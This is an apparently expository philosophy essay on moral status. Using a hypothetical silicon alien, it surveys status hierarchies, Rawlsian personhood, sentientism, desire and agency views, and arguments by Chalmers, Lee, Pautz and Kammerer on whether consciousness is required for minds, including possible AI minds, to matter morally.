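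Letting welfare count in two ways is not always a mistake. Prioritarians do it too, but they consider two different facts, the size of a benefit and its recipient's level of welfare, while a hierarchy based on capacity for welfare counts the same fact twice. Kagan could avoid this by basing status only on agency, the ability to have preferences and act on them. However, he allows both bases and thinks the choice between them makes little difference in practice.

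Agency also doesn't easily explain why a person's toothache should matter more than an equally bad pain in a dog. It more naturally explains why we should not deceive a person or run her life for her. Brouwer and van der Deijl, who think standing depends on sentience alone, ask why agency should affect status if it doesn't give a being standing.

### Minds that would outrank ours

If more developed minds have higher status, humans need not have the highest. Suppose the silicon alien has twice the status of a human. Without treatment, it will lose 10 units of welfare and the injured crew member will lose 15. Weighted by status, the alien's loss counts as 20, so the medic should treat the alien even though it has less welfare at stake. The alien takes priority because of its status, unlike a utility monster, which takes priority because it gains so much more welfare than anyone else.

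Many philosophers would resist this conclusion. *Superhuman Moral Standing* points out that the common phrase "full moral status" implies that nothing could have a higher status than ours. Kagan says the possibility of superior beings may be humbling but shouldn't bother us. He considers the view that status rises through the animal kingdom and levels off within the human range, but he can't see what would make that range special.

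A lower status would not leave humans unprotected. Kagan believes that animals count for less than people, but that our treatment of them is still a moral horror. By the same reasoning, superior aliens who farmed us would be doing something terrible. Brouwer and van der Deijl agree that Kagan convincingly answers the charge that his view would let superior beings enslave us.

But the aliens could still be right to put their own moderate losses ahead of our larger ones. Anyone who finds that unacceptable, but accepts our treating octopuses the same way, needs to explain how the cases differ. A believer in hierarchy can't say the difference is that we are human, because on this view moral status doesn't depend on species.

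### Ranking a mind with no human counterpart

So far we have assumed that we know how the alien ranks. Kagan broadly suggests that status depends on capacities for welfare and agency, with some allowance for what a being could become or could have been. A being can have much of one capacity and little of the other. Suppose we score the alien 9 for planning and 1 for feeling, and a dog 3 for planning and 6 for feeling. If both capacities count equally, the alien ranks higher, 10 to 9. If feeling counts double, the dog ranks higher, 15 to 11. The order depends on the weights, and we can't learn which weights to use by observing the alien more closely.

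Familiar capacities may also be the wrong ones to look for. Chimpanzees do well on tests of social awareness because they keep track of alliances and grudges. A solitary animal may do badly on the same tests but be good at something we haven't thought to measure. Valadez warns against relying on any single capacity. Metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states, was once a plausible mark of the higher mammals, but there is evidence that rats and honeybees have some too.

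A mind might also have a capacity that humans lack entirely. A mouse has no idea what a promise is, so it can't know what it is missing, and we may be in the same position. If we leave such a capacity out of the ranking, we rank minds by their resemblance to ours. If we include it, we have to decide how much it is worth without understanding it. We could value it by how much better or worse it lets the being's life go, but then we may again be counting capacity for welfare twice.

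Kagan's partial answer to the problem of precision is what he calls practical realism, which means judging moral rules by how well they would work for people with our actual knowledge and motives. People would make too many mistakes with a hundred levels of status, so Kagan expects about half a dozen at most. One level would cover all normal adult humans, which avoids the unwelcome result that cleverer people count for slightly more. We would usually assign animals a level by species or some broader group, and make exceptions for extraordinary individuals.

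His tentative list puts squid with dolphins, whales and great apes, just below persons. Dogs, pigs and parrots come next, then rabbits and cows, then fish, reptiles and most birds, with insects and spiders at the bottom. He offers it only as an illustration because, he says, he knows too little about what different animals can do. Octopuses would presumably go near squid, and bees would be in the lowest group.

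This method works best for animals whose relatives we have studied. The silicon alien has no relatives on Earth, so we would have to judge it individually, which Kagan thinks people do badly. His method also seems to make status depend on the abilities of whoever is judging. Martians who could assess minds more accurately might rightly use fifty levels, and a bee could then have one status for them and another for us. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a being's status gives every moral agent the same reasons.

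### Personhood as a threshold

Another view keeps a difference between persons and other moral patients but makes all persons equal. A being that passes a certain threshold is a person, and going further past it earns nothing extra. Beings below the threshold still matter, but they lack the special standing of persons. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar defend a version that comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. It bases equal standing on two moral powers:

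- **A capacity for a sense of justice.** The being can understand and apply principles of fair cooperation, and an effective desire to act from them normally moves it.
- **A capacity for a conception of the good.** The being can form, revise and rationally pursue its own view of what makes its life worthwhile.

Rawls requires both powers only to the minimum degree that a fully cooperating member of society needs. A brilliant judge and an ordinary juror are therefore equals. If the silicon alien has both powers, it is our equal too, however far its intelligence exceeds ours.

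Defenders of the threshold view can also answer Kagan's question about what makes the human range special. Fair cooperation is a practice that a being either can or can't fully take part in. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar connect the two powers with mutual justification. A being with a sense of justice can offer others reasons they could accept, and if it has a conception of the good, it has aims that others might help or hinder, so those others may owe it reasons in return. Both roles require only a certain level of ability, just as two people can make a binding contract even if one is much better at law.

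Rawls thought we owe animals compassion and humanity, but not justification, because they lack the two powers. Someone who accepts this can answer Kagan's distributive argument by saying that only those who cooperate with each other have claims to a fair share. Mice would then have no such claims, nor would elves living on a separate continent. Kagan finds it hard to believe that distribution matters greatly among people and not at all among animals. A Rawlsian can reply that distributive justice is about dividing what people produce together, and mice take no part in producing it.

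The threshold leaves open how much weight to give the suffering of those below it. One could hold that an octopus's pain matters as much as an equal human pain, and that persons have additional rights to justice and self-government. One could instead discount the octopus's pain, using something like Kagan's weights. Compassion alone is not enough to decide between these views.

The problem of species overlap also returns, because infants and some humans with severe cognitive impairments lack both powers. If an infant's potential counts, defenders of the theory must explain why potential is enough for equal status, and potential still does not cover humans who will never develop the powers.

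We can at least use the threshold to work out what to look for in unfamiliar minds. Since sentience is not a requirement, an artificial system could in principle qualify, though Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any existing one does. They also think artificial persons could be our equals without having exactly the same rights, since their lives and needs might be very different from ours.

The explorers could study the alien in the same way. Its grammar and teamwork suggest that it can cooperate, but a being may keep an agreement only because breaking it would be dangerous. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, what matters is whether it would remain committed to fair terms when defecting would serve its interests. The explorers could get some evidence of this by agreeing with the alien on where to drill and seeing whether it keeps the agreement once it has the upper hand. They would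 also need evidence that it has aims of its own that it can reconsider. If it lacked either capacity, it would not be a person on this view, but it could still be a moral patient.

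## What makes a mind count: feeling, experience, desire or agency

So far the explorers have assumed that sentience is enough to make the alien a moral patient. Hardly anyone in the debate would object. Philosophers disagree about whether a being could also be a moral patient without sentience, and about what it would need instead. There are four main views:

- Narrow sentientism: a being is a moral patient only if it can have experiences that feel good or bad.
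- Broad sentientism: a being is a moral patient only if it can have experiences of some kind, whether or not they feel good or bad.
- The desire view: a being is a moral patient if it has desires, even if it experiences nothing.
- The agency view: a being is a moral patient if it can set goals and act on them, even if it experiences nothing.

The two forms of sentientism each give a necessary condition for moral status, while the desire and agency views each give a sufficient one. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers says he called the two forms "broad" and "narrow" in early talks but now prefers "consciousness sentientism" and "affective sentientism".

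### Experiences that feel good or bad

Narrow sentientism goes back to Bentham's question about suffering. Singer defends it by arguing that a being that can't suffer or enjoy anything has no interests. A more recent defender, Declan Smithies, imagines a blob on the ocean floor whose only experience is an occasional sensation of brightness. The blob is conscious but indifferent to the brightness, and more or less light wouldn't make its life better or worse. Smithies concludes that it has no interests and no moral standing.

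Smithies's general argument, as Chalmers reports it, has two parts. The first, a principle from Peter Railton, is that nothing is good for a person unless it connects with what he would find attractive if he were rational and aware. The second is that whatever justifies an action ultimately derives from feeling. Smithies illustrates the second part with Radioman, a character invented by Warren Quinn, who has a brute disposition to turn on radios but no interest in the news and no pleasure in the music. Smithies, like Quinn, thinks Radioman has no good reason to turn the radios on and doesn't really want to. If a creature without feelings is like Radioman in everything it does, nothing it pursues is worth anything to it, and we can't harm it by getting in its way.

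### The Vulcan case

Chalmers's counterexample, the "philosophical Vulcan", has a much richer mind than the blob. She consciously perceives, thinks and acts, but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. The Vulcans of *Star Trek*, by contrast, have emotions and learn to control them. A philosophical Vulcan may still pursue goals, such as advancing science or helping those around her, because she judges them important. Chalmers knows of no human like this. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, is about halfway to being one. She doesn't feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of pleasant experiences.

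If a runaway trolley will kill either one ordinary human or five Vulcans, and you must choose which, Chalmers has no doubt that you should save the Vulcans. He also thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to avoid an hour's drive. He judges killing a Vulcan to be roughly as bad as killing a human, and if he is right, narrow sentientism is false.

Smithies suspects that people who share this intuition are confusing mattering for one's own sake with mattering because of what one does for others. A forest matters in the second way, and perhaps a Vulcan matters only in that way too. Chalmers replies that the killing would seem just about as bad even if the Vulcan's death affected nobody else. That answers Smithies, but there is another reason to be cautious about the intuition. Anyone who pictures a scientist with a family and a career will find it hard not to picture someone who dreads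 dying, even though a Vulcan feels no dread.

Chalmers also has an argument that depends less on imagining a Vulcan. Suppose an ordinary person's feelings range from −100 to +100, and a very placid person's from −1 to +1. If the placid person matters as much as anyone else, it would be odd if losing that last unit of feeling left her with no moral standing. If she matters only a hundredth as much, then real people with muted feelings matter less than excitable ones, which Chalmers thinks is obviously false.

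Narrow sentientists would do best to accept the jump, since any condition for moral standing creates one. Broad sentientism has one between the faintest experience and none. But narrow sentientists still have to say how much the placid person would lose by dying. If only feelings affect welfare, she would lose a hundredth as much as other people, so a rescuer should almost always let her drown and save somebody else. If her friendships and knowledge are also good for her, she would lose a lot, but then it is hard to see why the same things wouldn't be good for a Vulcan.

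Some critics deny that Vulcans are possible because they think every conscious state involves some feeling. Chalmers answers that many perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and that standard scientific models of affect include a neutral point. But this doesn't prove that Vulcans are possible, since a mind with neutral moments might still need the capacity for feeling to be conscious. The critics would have to show that every conscious mind has this capacity, which is harder to do if some conscious states are neutral.

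### Motivation without feeling

On some theories, to desire something is partly to feel pleased at getting it or at the prospect. Vulcans would then have no desires, and arguably no interests either. In response, Chalmers cites neuroscience that assigns "wanting" and "liking" to different brain systems, each of which can operate without the other. People also do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure.

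Chalmers denies that Vulcans are like Radioman. A Vulcan works on physics because she thinks physics is important, whereas Radioman sees no reason to turn on radios. Smithies objects that her belief can't justify her work unless something else justifies the belief, in which case that other thing is the real justification. Chalmers replies that one could raise the same regress about mathematical beliefs. The usual ways of stopping it there, such as treating some beliefs as basic, should also work for beliefs about what is important.

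Luke Roelofs responds to the Vulcan case with a middle position called motivational sentientism. In this view, moral status depends on motivating consciousness, which means any experience that presents its subject with reasons for action. Pain does this, and so does a Vulcan's conscious judgement that an experiment is worth running. The blob's flashes of brightness don't, so only the Vulcan counts, which fits our intuitions about both cases.

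Chalmers thinks this view is much better than narrow sentientism but may still exclude too many beings. He imagines pure thinkers, who have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics and philosophy but no senses, no feelings and no motivation to act. He thinks killing one would be a very serious wrong. But a pure thinker presumably has a conscious motive to go on thinking, and Chalmers is unsure whether a being could think without any such motive.

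This counterexample is weaker than the Vulcan one. The Vulcan's claim to moral consideration also seems to depend largely on her motives. Suppose we take away her research, her family and her wish to help, so that she only watches the weather and doesn't care what it does. Her experience may be as vivid as before, but killing her would no longer obviously be like killing a person.

### Experience of any kind

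The usual argument that a mind must be conscious to count uses zombies, philosophers' term for beings that function like humans but experience nothing. Chalmers tests his intuitions with three choices. He would clearly save one conscious human over one zombie. He would also save one human over five zombies, though less confidently. He doesn't know what to think about a choice between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies.

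In practice he would let the chicken die, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. Suppose the planet has a billion of them, and there is one chance in a thousand that a zombie matters as much as a chicken. The zombies then matter, in expectation, as much as a million chickens. The choices involving a human show at most that a zombie matters less than a human. To show that zombies don't matter at all, we would have to be confident that we should save the chicken over the zombies, and few people are.

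Chalmers speculates about why consciousness might be necessary for a mind to count. Knowledge, friendship and success may have value beyond the experience of having them, but he thinks they can be valuable only to a being for whom things have some meaning, and that things have meaning only for conscious beings.

Some broad sentientists add that any experience is enough for moral standing, so the blob would have it. Chalmers is inclined to accept this but isn't sure. He is drawn to the view that any kind of consciousness gives a being partial moral status and that conscious thought gives it full status. He admits that evidence of conscious thought in animals might challenge the second claim.

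Lee distinguishes having a welfare level of zero from having no welfare level at all, which makes the blob less of a problem. The blob could then be a welfare subject whose level stays at zero whatever anyone does. It would have moral standing, but this would hardly affect how we should act, because we could neither help nor harm it.

### Conscious but indifferent

The choice between broad and narrow sentientism makes little practical difference for most animals. Chalmers thinks affect is among the most primitive kinds of consciousness in evolutionary terms, so if insects are conscious at all, they very plausibly feel pain. He is more worried about artificial minds, because engineers have standard ways of building something like perception and thought but no agreed way of building something like affect. The first conscious machines might therefore be Vulcans, which are conscious but lack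 affect.

Jan Henrik Wasserziehr defends a similar conclusion in *Are Conscious Machines Valuers?* (2026). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he grants for the sake of argument that a system could be conscious just by performing the right computations, described at a coarse level, but argues that we would still have no reason to assume that its consciousness was valenced by default. On his naturalistic view of value, valence presupposes a being for whom things can be good or bad non-derivatively (not just because of someone else's purposes). A low battery is bad for the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, who wants clean floors. If it isn't also bad for the vacuum cleaner, Wasserziehr's view gives us no reason to expect that the low battery would feel bad to the machine, even if the machine were conscious of it.

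*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* raises the opposite possibility, that consciousness necessarily involves valence. Alternatively, the step from conscious to sentient AI might be much easier than the step from non-conscious to conscious AI. Neither possibility refutes Wasserziehr, who objects only to taking valence for granted. Wasserziehr's earlier paper, *The moral ambiguity of the AI consciousness debate* (2025), complained that standard accounts of the moral status of sentient beings presuppose valenced consciousness, while recent claims about artificial consciousness often neglect it.

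His premise about value is also a problem for narrow sentientists. Singer thinks a being has interests because it can feel. But if a being can have valenced experiences only when things can already be good or bad for it, then feeling can't be what makes things good or bad for it. A narrow sentientist could reply that these earlier goods, like water for a fern, have no moral weight until a subject feels something about them.

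If consciousness and valence can each occur without the other, investigators may be able to rule out sentience without solving the problem of consciousness. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that a being with no valenced states is either not conscious or has a "Vulcan consciousness", and is not sentient in either case. Investigators would therefore test whether the being has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) calls this functional valence and discusses the view that it is necessary for sentience but not sufficient, since the being must also experience it. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, starts from the idea that valenced experiences represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. If the explorers found no functional valence in the alien, a narrow sentientist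 would let them drill, but a broad sentientist would still want to know whether it was conscious.

### Desire without experience

The best argument for the desire view starts with human welfare. Robert Nozick's experience machine would give people whatever experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. If one person in the machine and another in the world had exactly the same experiences, the second would seem to have the better life because she really does what she wants. If satisfied desires can improve a life without changing what it feels like, perhaps they can improve the life of a being that experiences nothing. Chalmers, who rejects the view that only feelings affect welfare, concedes that it isn't obvious why unconscious desires shouldn't count.

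Imagine a zombie astronomer who has spent thirty years building a telescope. She has turned down better jobs to finish it, and she can explain why it matters. The night before she is due to use it, a vandal smashes it. On the desire view, he has harmed her even though she experiences nothing.

Now suppose the astronomer is a Vulcan. She is conscious, but she feels no disappointment and would have felt no joy if the telescope had worked. Chalmers thinks her thwarted desire matters morally. He does not have the same intuition about the zombie's, though he says his views on zombies are unsettled. If the two astronomers want the same thing and neither would have enjoyed getting it, it is hard to say what difference the Vulcan's experience makes. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, Shepherd (2024) thinks the Vulcan case should move us from narrow to broad sentientism, but that anyone who accepts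 broad sentientism should then feel pressure to stop requiring consciousness at all. Chalmers can answer that the telescope means something only to the Vulcan, but this comes close to repeating that consciousness is necessary.

Other philosophers question the importance of consciousness more directly. Neil Levy doubts that it explains as much of the value of our lives as people commonly suppose. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists him among those who base moral standing on mental phenomena that don't depend on a capacity for consciousness, such as certain kinds of desire or agency. François Kammerer's challenge rests on the unreliability of introspection, which is how we seem to learn that our experiences matter. Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* defends the importance of conscious experience against Kammerer's argument.

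Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini apply the desire view to language agents, programs that use a language model to store memories, make plans and carry them out. They combine theories of mental states such as desire with leading theories of welfare, and conclude that some of these agents could have welfare without being conscious. The argument works only if the agent's goals are real desires and satisfying them is good for the agent. Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that they haven't shown that welfare is possible without consciousness. He adds that the implications of their arguments are more counterintuitive than those they criticise in views that require consciousness.

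The desire view may count too many things as having desires. Suppose someone builds a device that searches for radios, switches them on, and gets around any obstacle we put in its way. If this is desire, we harm the device by hiding the radios. To avoid that result, a desire theorist has to say what desire involves besides persistence. If it involves judging that a goal is worth pursuing, the device is excluded, but the zombie astronomer may still qualify. If it involves conscious experience, as some philosophers hold, she doesn't qualify either, and the desire view no longer conflicts with broad sentientism.

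### Agency

An agent must have desires and be able to act on them. Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers have desires and emotions but aren't agents, because they can't move or do anything about the weather they watch. Kagan holds that either agency or sentience alone is enough for moral standing, so he can include the Weather Watchers because of their emotions.

The view is plausible because much of what we owe one another concerns our choices rather than our feelings. It is usually wrong to deceive someone even if she never finds out or feels worse. If the silicon alien has no experiences but has planned its settlement for decades, revising the plan as conditions changed, the drill would still wreck its project. Delon, in *Agential value*, argues that non-sentient beings could have moral status if they were "sites of valence", and that valence doesn't require sentience. He uses the word more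 broadly than usual. *Do bots feel bad?* notes that many theorists think valence is essentially experienced, though a few accept unconscious valence.

Companies are a difficult case for the agency view. An airline adopts, changes and acts on goals, but when it goes bankrupt we worry about the staff and passengers, not the airline. Lee says that only a minority of philosophers regard corporations or plants as welfare subjects. A defender of the view could say that the airline merely carries out the aims of the people who run it. That may be true, but we may also sympathise more readily with the zombie astronomer because she looks and talks like a human. If that is why she seems to matter, our reaction is not evidence of what an alien agent is owed.

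### Whether sentientism is a prejudice

Kagan argues that Singer, who calls speciesism a prejudice, is open to a similar charge because he gives no weight to the interests of beings that can't feel. If Singer replies that almost everyone finds sentience morally relevant, a speciesist can say the same about being human. Kagan concludes that "speciesism is no more a mere prejudice than sentientism."

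Lee, who uses "sentientism" for the broad version, sets out the charge as an argument parallel to Singer's:

1. Equal interests matter equally.
2. If sentientism is true, the interests of conscious beings matter more than the equal interests of non-conscious beings.
3. Therefore, sentientism is false.

He accepts the first premise and rejects the second. We can ask whose interests matter more only if both sides have interests, and a sentientist will usually deny that non-conscious beings have any. Lee's central claim is that some non-humans clearly have interests, but no non-conscious being clearly does. "Clearly" means that the claim is accepted almost universally and has wide support among philosophers. Nearly everyone agrees that an octopus in pain is worse off for it, but there is no comparable agreement about any plant, company or zombie.

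Lee therefore redefines sentientism as the view that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject. On this definition, a sentientist doesn't discount anybody's interests, so can accept that equal interests matter equally.

Lee argues that reading the second premise as a conditional doesn't rescue it. On that reading, a conscious being's interests would matter more than a non-conscious being's if non-conscious beings had any. If they have none, this is trivially true, just as it is trivially true that all unicorns are bad-tempered. But it is then also trivially true that the two sets of interests matter equally. Sentientism and its denial would both be true, so the dispute can't be about this conditional.

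A speciesist could copy Lee's strategy and claim that only humans have interests, so she wouldn't be discounting anyone's interests either. Lee replies that the speciesist has a far heavier burden of proof, because she must deny that an animal can ever be better or worse off.

Whether Lee begs the question against desire theories of welfare depends on how much we take him to have proved. He needs to claim only that it is controversial whether the zombie astronomer has interests, not that it has none. A desire theorist can grant this, since desire theorists themselves disagree about whether a being must be conscious to have desires. The argument is therefore a fair answer to Kagan's comparison, because the claim that non-conscious beings have interests needs a defence that the claim about octopuses doesn't.

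Going further and dismissing the astronomer because her interests are unclear would beg the question. If unconscious desires are possible and satisfying them is good for whoever has them, she has interests, and ignoring them violates the principle that Singer uses against speciesists. The agreement that Lee relies on also comes mostly from cases of humans and other animals, in which wanting and feeling normally occur together, so it gives us little guidance about a mind in which they might not.

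## Whether consciousness must resemble ours to matter

Bats find their way in the dark by making high-pitched calls and listening to the echoes. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, used them to show that we can be sure an animal has experiences without being able to grasp what they are like. He chose bats rather than wasps or flounders because people tend to doubt that animals further from us have any experience at all. A person who imagines hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects in his mouth at dusk learns only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat, and he thought we could not work this out from human experience.

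He also reversed the case by imagining intelligent Martians who study us and can't form any idea of human experience. If they concluded that there is nothing it is like to be human, we would know they were wrong. We would be making the same mistake if we dismissed a Martian's experiences because we couldn't imagine them.

We also don't need to imagine an experience to see that it matters. Jo Cameron, who feels no physical pain, can know that she shouldn't burn anyone without knowing what a burn feels like. Similarly, the explorers can't excuse the drilling by saying that they have no idea what it would be like for the silicon alien.

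Our inability to imagine what it is like to be something isn't evidence for or against its having experiences. Nobody can imagine what it is like to be a rock, probably because it isn't like anything. We have other grounds for confidence that bats have experiences, such as their mammalian brains and common ancestry with us, but with an alien we would have only its behaviour.

Nagel's bat has experiences, even though we can't grasp what they are like. A mind might differ from ours more radically by having something else in place of experiences.

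### Lee's aliens

Most people would say that such a mind lacks what matters most. Schwitzgebel writes in *AI Mimics and AI Children* that consciousness "makes all the difference to how we think about and value something". Geoffrey Lee (not the Lee who wrote *Speciesism and Sentientism*) argues in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness* (2012) that this view is hard to maintain if reductive materialism is true. Reductive materialism holds that consciousness simply is some complex physical or functional property, as water is H2O.

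Suppose human consciousness consists in neurons across the brain firing in step, forty times a second, which brings together information from different parts of the mind. Lee imagines aliens who also bring information together but have nothing like neurons, so nothing in them fires in step. If we assume they are therefore not conscious, they still have a state that does for them what consciousness does for us. We can also imagine that when something injures them, such a state makes them stop what they are doing, protect the wound and avoid the place afterwards.

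Lee calls a property consciousness-like if its functional role resembles the role of consciousness in humans. A being is quasi-conscious if it has a consciousness-like property that is *as significant as* consciousness. Lee stipulates that the aliens have a consciousness-like state, but it takes an argument to show that they are quasi-conscious. The significance can be descriptive, if the property marks a deep division in nature; epistemic, if it affects what a being can know or reasonably believe; or moral, if it affects how we should treat the being. Lee argues that if reductive materialism is true, so is deflationary pluralism, his name for the view, contrary to common sense, that a being can be quasi-conscious without being conscious.

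His argument in the paper concerns descriptive significance, and he leaves the moral kind for elsewhere. He does remark that we think a zombie's pain isn't bad *because* it is nothing like real pain, so we ordinarily take the moral difference to rest on a natural one. If we add that thought as a premise, his argument extends to morality:

1. If reductive materialism is true, consciousness is a complex physical property.
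2. Introspection does not reveal the nature of such a property.
3. The significance of a complex property depends on its nature, and perhaps on its physical surroundings.
4. So, if reductive materialism is true, someone who knows the nature of consciousness from the outside can judge its significance better than we can by introspection.
5. From the outside, the aliens' state appears to mark as deep a division in nature as consciousness does.
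6. Consciousness matters more, morally, than a state with a similar role only if it marks a deeper division in nature.
7. So, if reductive materialism is true, we have reason to think that the aliens' state matters as much as ours.

To support the fifth premise, Lee imagines a brilliant scientist who is not conscious and has never introspected, but who knows everything about how humans and the aliens work. The scientist sees that one way of bringing information together explains a great deal about human behaviour, and that another explains just as much about the aliens'. Lee doubts the scientist would find anything special about the human way.

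### Whether the aliens are conscious after all

A functionalist might object that the aliens *are* conscious, because consciousness requires only playing the right functional role. Pober and Schwitzgebel would also dispute the assumption that consciousness requires neurons, since their Copernican argument supports the view that it can occur in unfamiliar materials.

Lee replies with two examples, a human baby and Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. We are confident that the baby is conscious, although its mind is organised very differently from an adult's. Data behaves much like an adult but is built quite differently inside. If both are conscious because they share some form of organisation, that organisation may have to be so abstract that a bumblebee or a smartphone has it too. It would then be odd to regard consciousness as uniquely important. Lee prefers to say that the baby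 and Data resemble adult humans in different ways, and that each has a state as significant as consciousness, whether or not both are conscious.

This objection does not weaken the aliens' claim to moral consideration. If they are conscious, they meet the consciousness requirement that the argument was meant to refute.

### Trusting the view from inside

The fourth premise is more controversial. Someone in agony seems to know directly that her state is bad. If that state turns out to be a pattern of firing neurons, she may conclude that the pattern matters, even if it looks unremarkable to a scientist. Lee calls this a top-down approach because we start from the conviction that consciousness is significant and infer that whatever it turns out to be is significant too.

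John Hawthorne defends this approach with the example of truth. Suppose truth is a complicated relation between sentences and the world, and truth* is a slightly different relation. If someone tells you that your hair is on fire, you care whether that is true, not whether it is true*. An outsider comparing the two definitions might see no reason for this preference, but you would be right to have it. Lee answers that each concept needs separate treatment. He also doubts that looking inward could reveal a property's significance when it doesn't reveal what the property is.

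*Aliens versus Materialists (Part II)* describes alien scientists whose impressive theory of cats' brains never mentions what it is like to be a cat. Critics of materialism argue that these aliens know less about cats than we do. Materialists can answer that the aliens have described the cats' experience in different terms. Even if they are right, a scientist who has never been in pain might be a poor judge of how much pain matters.

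Even if we trust introspection completely, it can support only half of the common-sense view. A person in agony can learn through introspection that her own state is bad, but not whether the aliens' state matters, because she has never been in it. To show that their state doesn't matter, we would need a further argument, not based on introspection, that *only* consciousness matters.

Lee considers and rejects one such argument, that consciousness is what makes beliefs and actions reasonable rather than merely caused. If the argument is correct, we might think of the aliens as complicated machinery with no reasons for anything they do. Lee replies that the aliens' beliefs about their surroundings could be as reliable as ours and as well connected to one another. Anyone who still denied that those beliefs were justified would have to insist, without further explanation, that justification requires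 consciousness.

The sixth premise, which extends the argument to morality, also needs more defence than Lee's remark gives it. Lee measures the depth of a division in nature by how much it explains, and he admits that this may not be what people mean when they call consciousness significant. He thinks consciousness might still be important even if it had no effects. Someone who agrees could accept that the aliens' state explains as much as ours and still think that only ours is worth caring about.

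### Pautz's reply

Adam Pautz agrees that reductive materialists can't explain what is special about consciousness, but he thinks this shows that reductive materialism is false. In *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness* (2017), he imagines a planet where every object has a black, grey or white shell around a brightly coloured core. A very fast chemical process ties the two colours together, so black shells always contain red cores. When Mary, who lives there, looks at a black rock, her brain state depends on the black of the shell and, one causal step further back, on the red of the core. She sees the black but is not conscious of the red.

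On the materialist theory that Pautz considers most promising, being conscious of a colour consists in having a brain state that is available to thought and tracks the colour in the right way, here called tracking-17. Mary sees black and is wholly unaware of a hidden red, but she also bears a relation to the red, tracking-18, which differs from tracking-17 only by one extra causal link. If being conscious of something just is tracking-17, then her relation to the black is almost identical to her relation to the red. Pautz finds this absurd. He compares it to saying that your headache has gone and you are now in a state almost exactly like it, which happens not to be an experience.

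He then asks what Mary has reason to believe. Seeing black, grey and white gives her a reason to believe that black is more like grey than like white. The cores of those objects are red, reddish-orange and green, and she bears tracking-18 to all three. If tracking-18 gives her no reasons, a tiny physical difference separates a relation that gives reasons from one that gives none. Pautz thinks that would be like having a reason to stop one pain but no reason to stop another that is almost as bad. If tracking-18 does give her reasons, she has a reason to believe that red is more like reddish-orange than like green, although she has never seen these colours or heard anything about them. He finds neither answer acceptable and concludes that we can't define consciousness in physical terms. He treats it as a basic relation between minds and what they are aware of. This view is still compatible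 with a form of materialism on which physical facts give rise to consciousness.

A reductive materialist can answer that Mary knows by introspection that she sees black and doesn't see red, but introspection may not show her how alike the two underlying relations are. Lee warns that when we judge the significance of consciousness by imagining it from the inside, we may be relying on the kind of evidence that reductive materialism calls into question.

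Pautz's examples also mainly concern knowledge and belief, but his 2017 project statement, *New Arguments for an Emergentist Theory of Consciousness*, proposes to use consciousness as a starting point for explaining value as well as reasons. If he succeeds, Lee's aliens differ deeply from us, because we assumed that they aren't conscious. But the explorers still wouldn't know whether the silicon alien belongs with us or with Lee's aliens. They would have to find out which physical systems give rise to the basic relation, and silicon might do so just as neurons do.

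### Value in a wider class of states

One can instead accept the conclusion of Lee's extended argument and widen the class of states that matter. Levy (2020) does something similar for insects in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*. He grants that the evidence of consciousness in arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs, is better than people usually think, but says one can still reasonably doubt that they are conscious. He therefore bases much of a being's moral standing on mental states that may have no felt quality.

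This would let the explorers take Lee's aliens seriously without first solving the problem of consciousness. But it is hard to know where the wider class ends. Scientists describe unconscious systems in the human brain as representing things, and few people think those systems have moral claims of their own. Lee allows that quasi-conscious beings may have no natural property in common, apart from each having some consciousness-like property that is significant enough. The explorers may therefore have no single feature to look for.

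Lee's definition still takes humans as its model, since a state is consciousness-like only if it does roughly what consciousness does in us. If the silicon alien's mind has a central state with an entirely different role, Lee's argument doesn't show whether that state matters.

A further problem is that two states may be equally significant because neither matters much. Someone could accept that our state and the aliens' are equally significant and conclude that neither has the special value we thought ours had.

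### Ethics without consciousness

Kammerer (2022) argues in *Ethics Without Sentience* that if materialism is true, phenomenal consciousness (the subjective experience Nagel was writing about) is probably not particularly important for ethics, and that we should develop an ethics that doesn't depend on it. One problem is that materialists have reason to think there is no sharp fact about where consciousness begins, which makes it an awkward basis for a fundamental moral distinction. Another is that introspection is unreliable. Dung has tried to answer both points, but Kammerer argues that the reply has three flaws and that the threat to consciousness's moral importance remains.

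Illusionists such as Kammerer think introspection is mistaken, not just incomplete. They accept that a person with toothache is in a real state that makes her groan and ring the dentist, but they deny that this state has the inner feel she thinks it has. In their view, the brain misrepresents its own states as having such a feel, much as a straight stick looks bent when half in water.

If only felt pain is bad in itself, and illusionists are right that felt pain does not exist, then torture does nothing bad in itself to its victim. We are surely more certain that torture is bad for its victim than we are of any theory of why. An illusionist therefore has to explain the badness of torture by something that does exist, such as the victim being in a state they desperately want to end.

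The aliens might be in a state like that too. On an illusionist's view, humans have no inner feel that the aliens lack, so we can't discount the aliens for lacking one. Biologists would no longer ask whether an octopus *really feels* an injury, beyond the injury's effects on what it attends to, wants and avoids. The drawback is that very simple devices also avoid damage. Other philosophers can say that an octopus counts and a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't because only the octopus feels anything. Illusionists have to draw the line by what the two can do, and they face the same problem that desire theorists had with the machine that hunts for radios.

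### Borderline consciousness

Lee argues that if consciousness is a physical property, it probably depends on quantities that vary continuously, so any exact point at which it begins would be arbitrary. Many people find this hard to believe because they think a being must be either conscious or not. Even a faint ache is definitely an experience, so it doesn't help us imagine a borderline case. Lee suspects the difficulty lies in our imagination. We can't imagine from the inside being neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious, but we can't imagine being unconscious from the inside either, and people obviously are unconscious at times.

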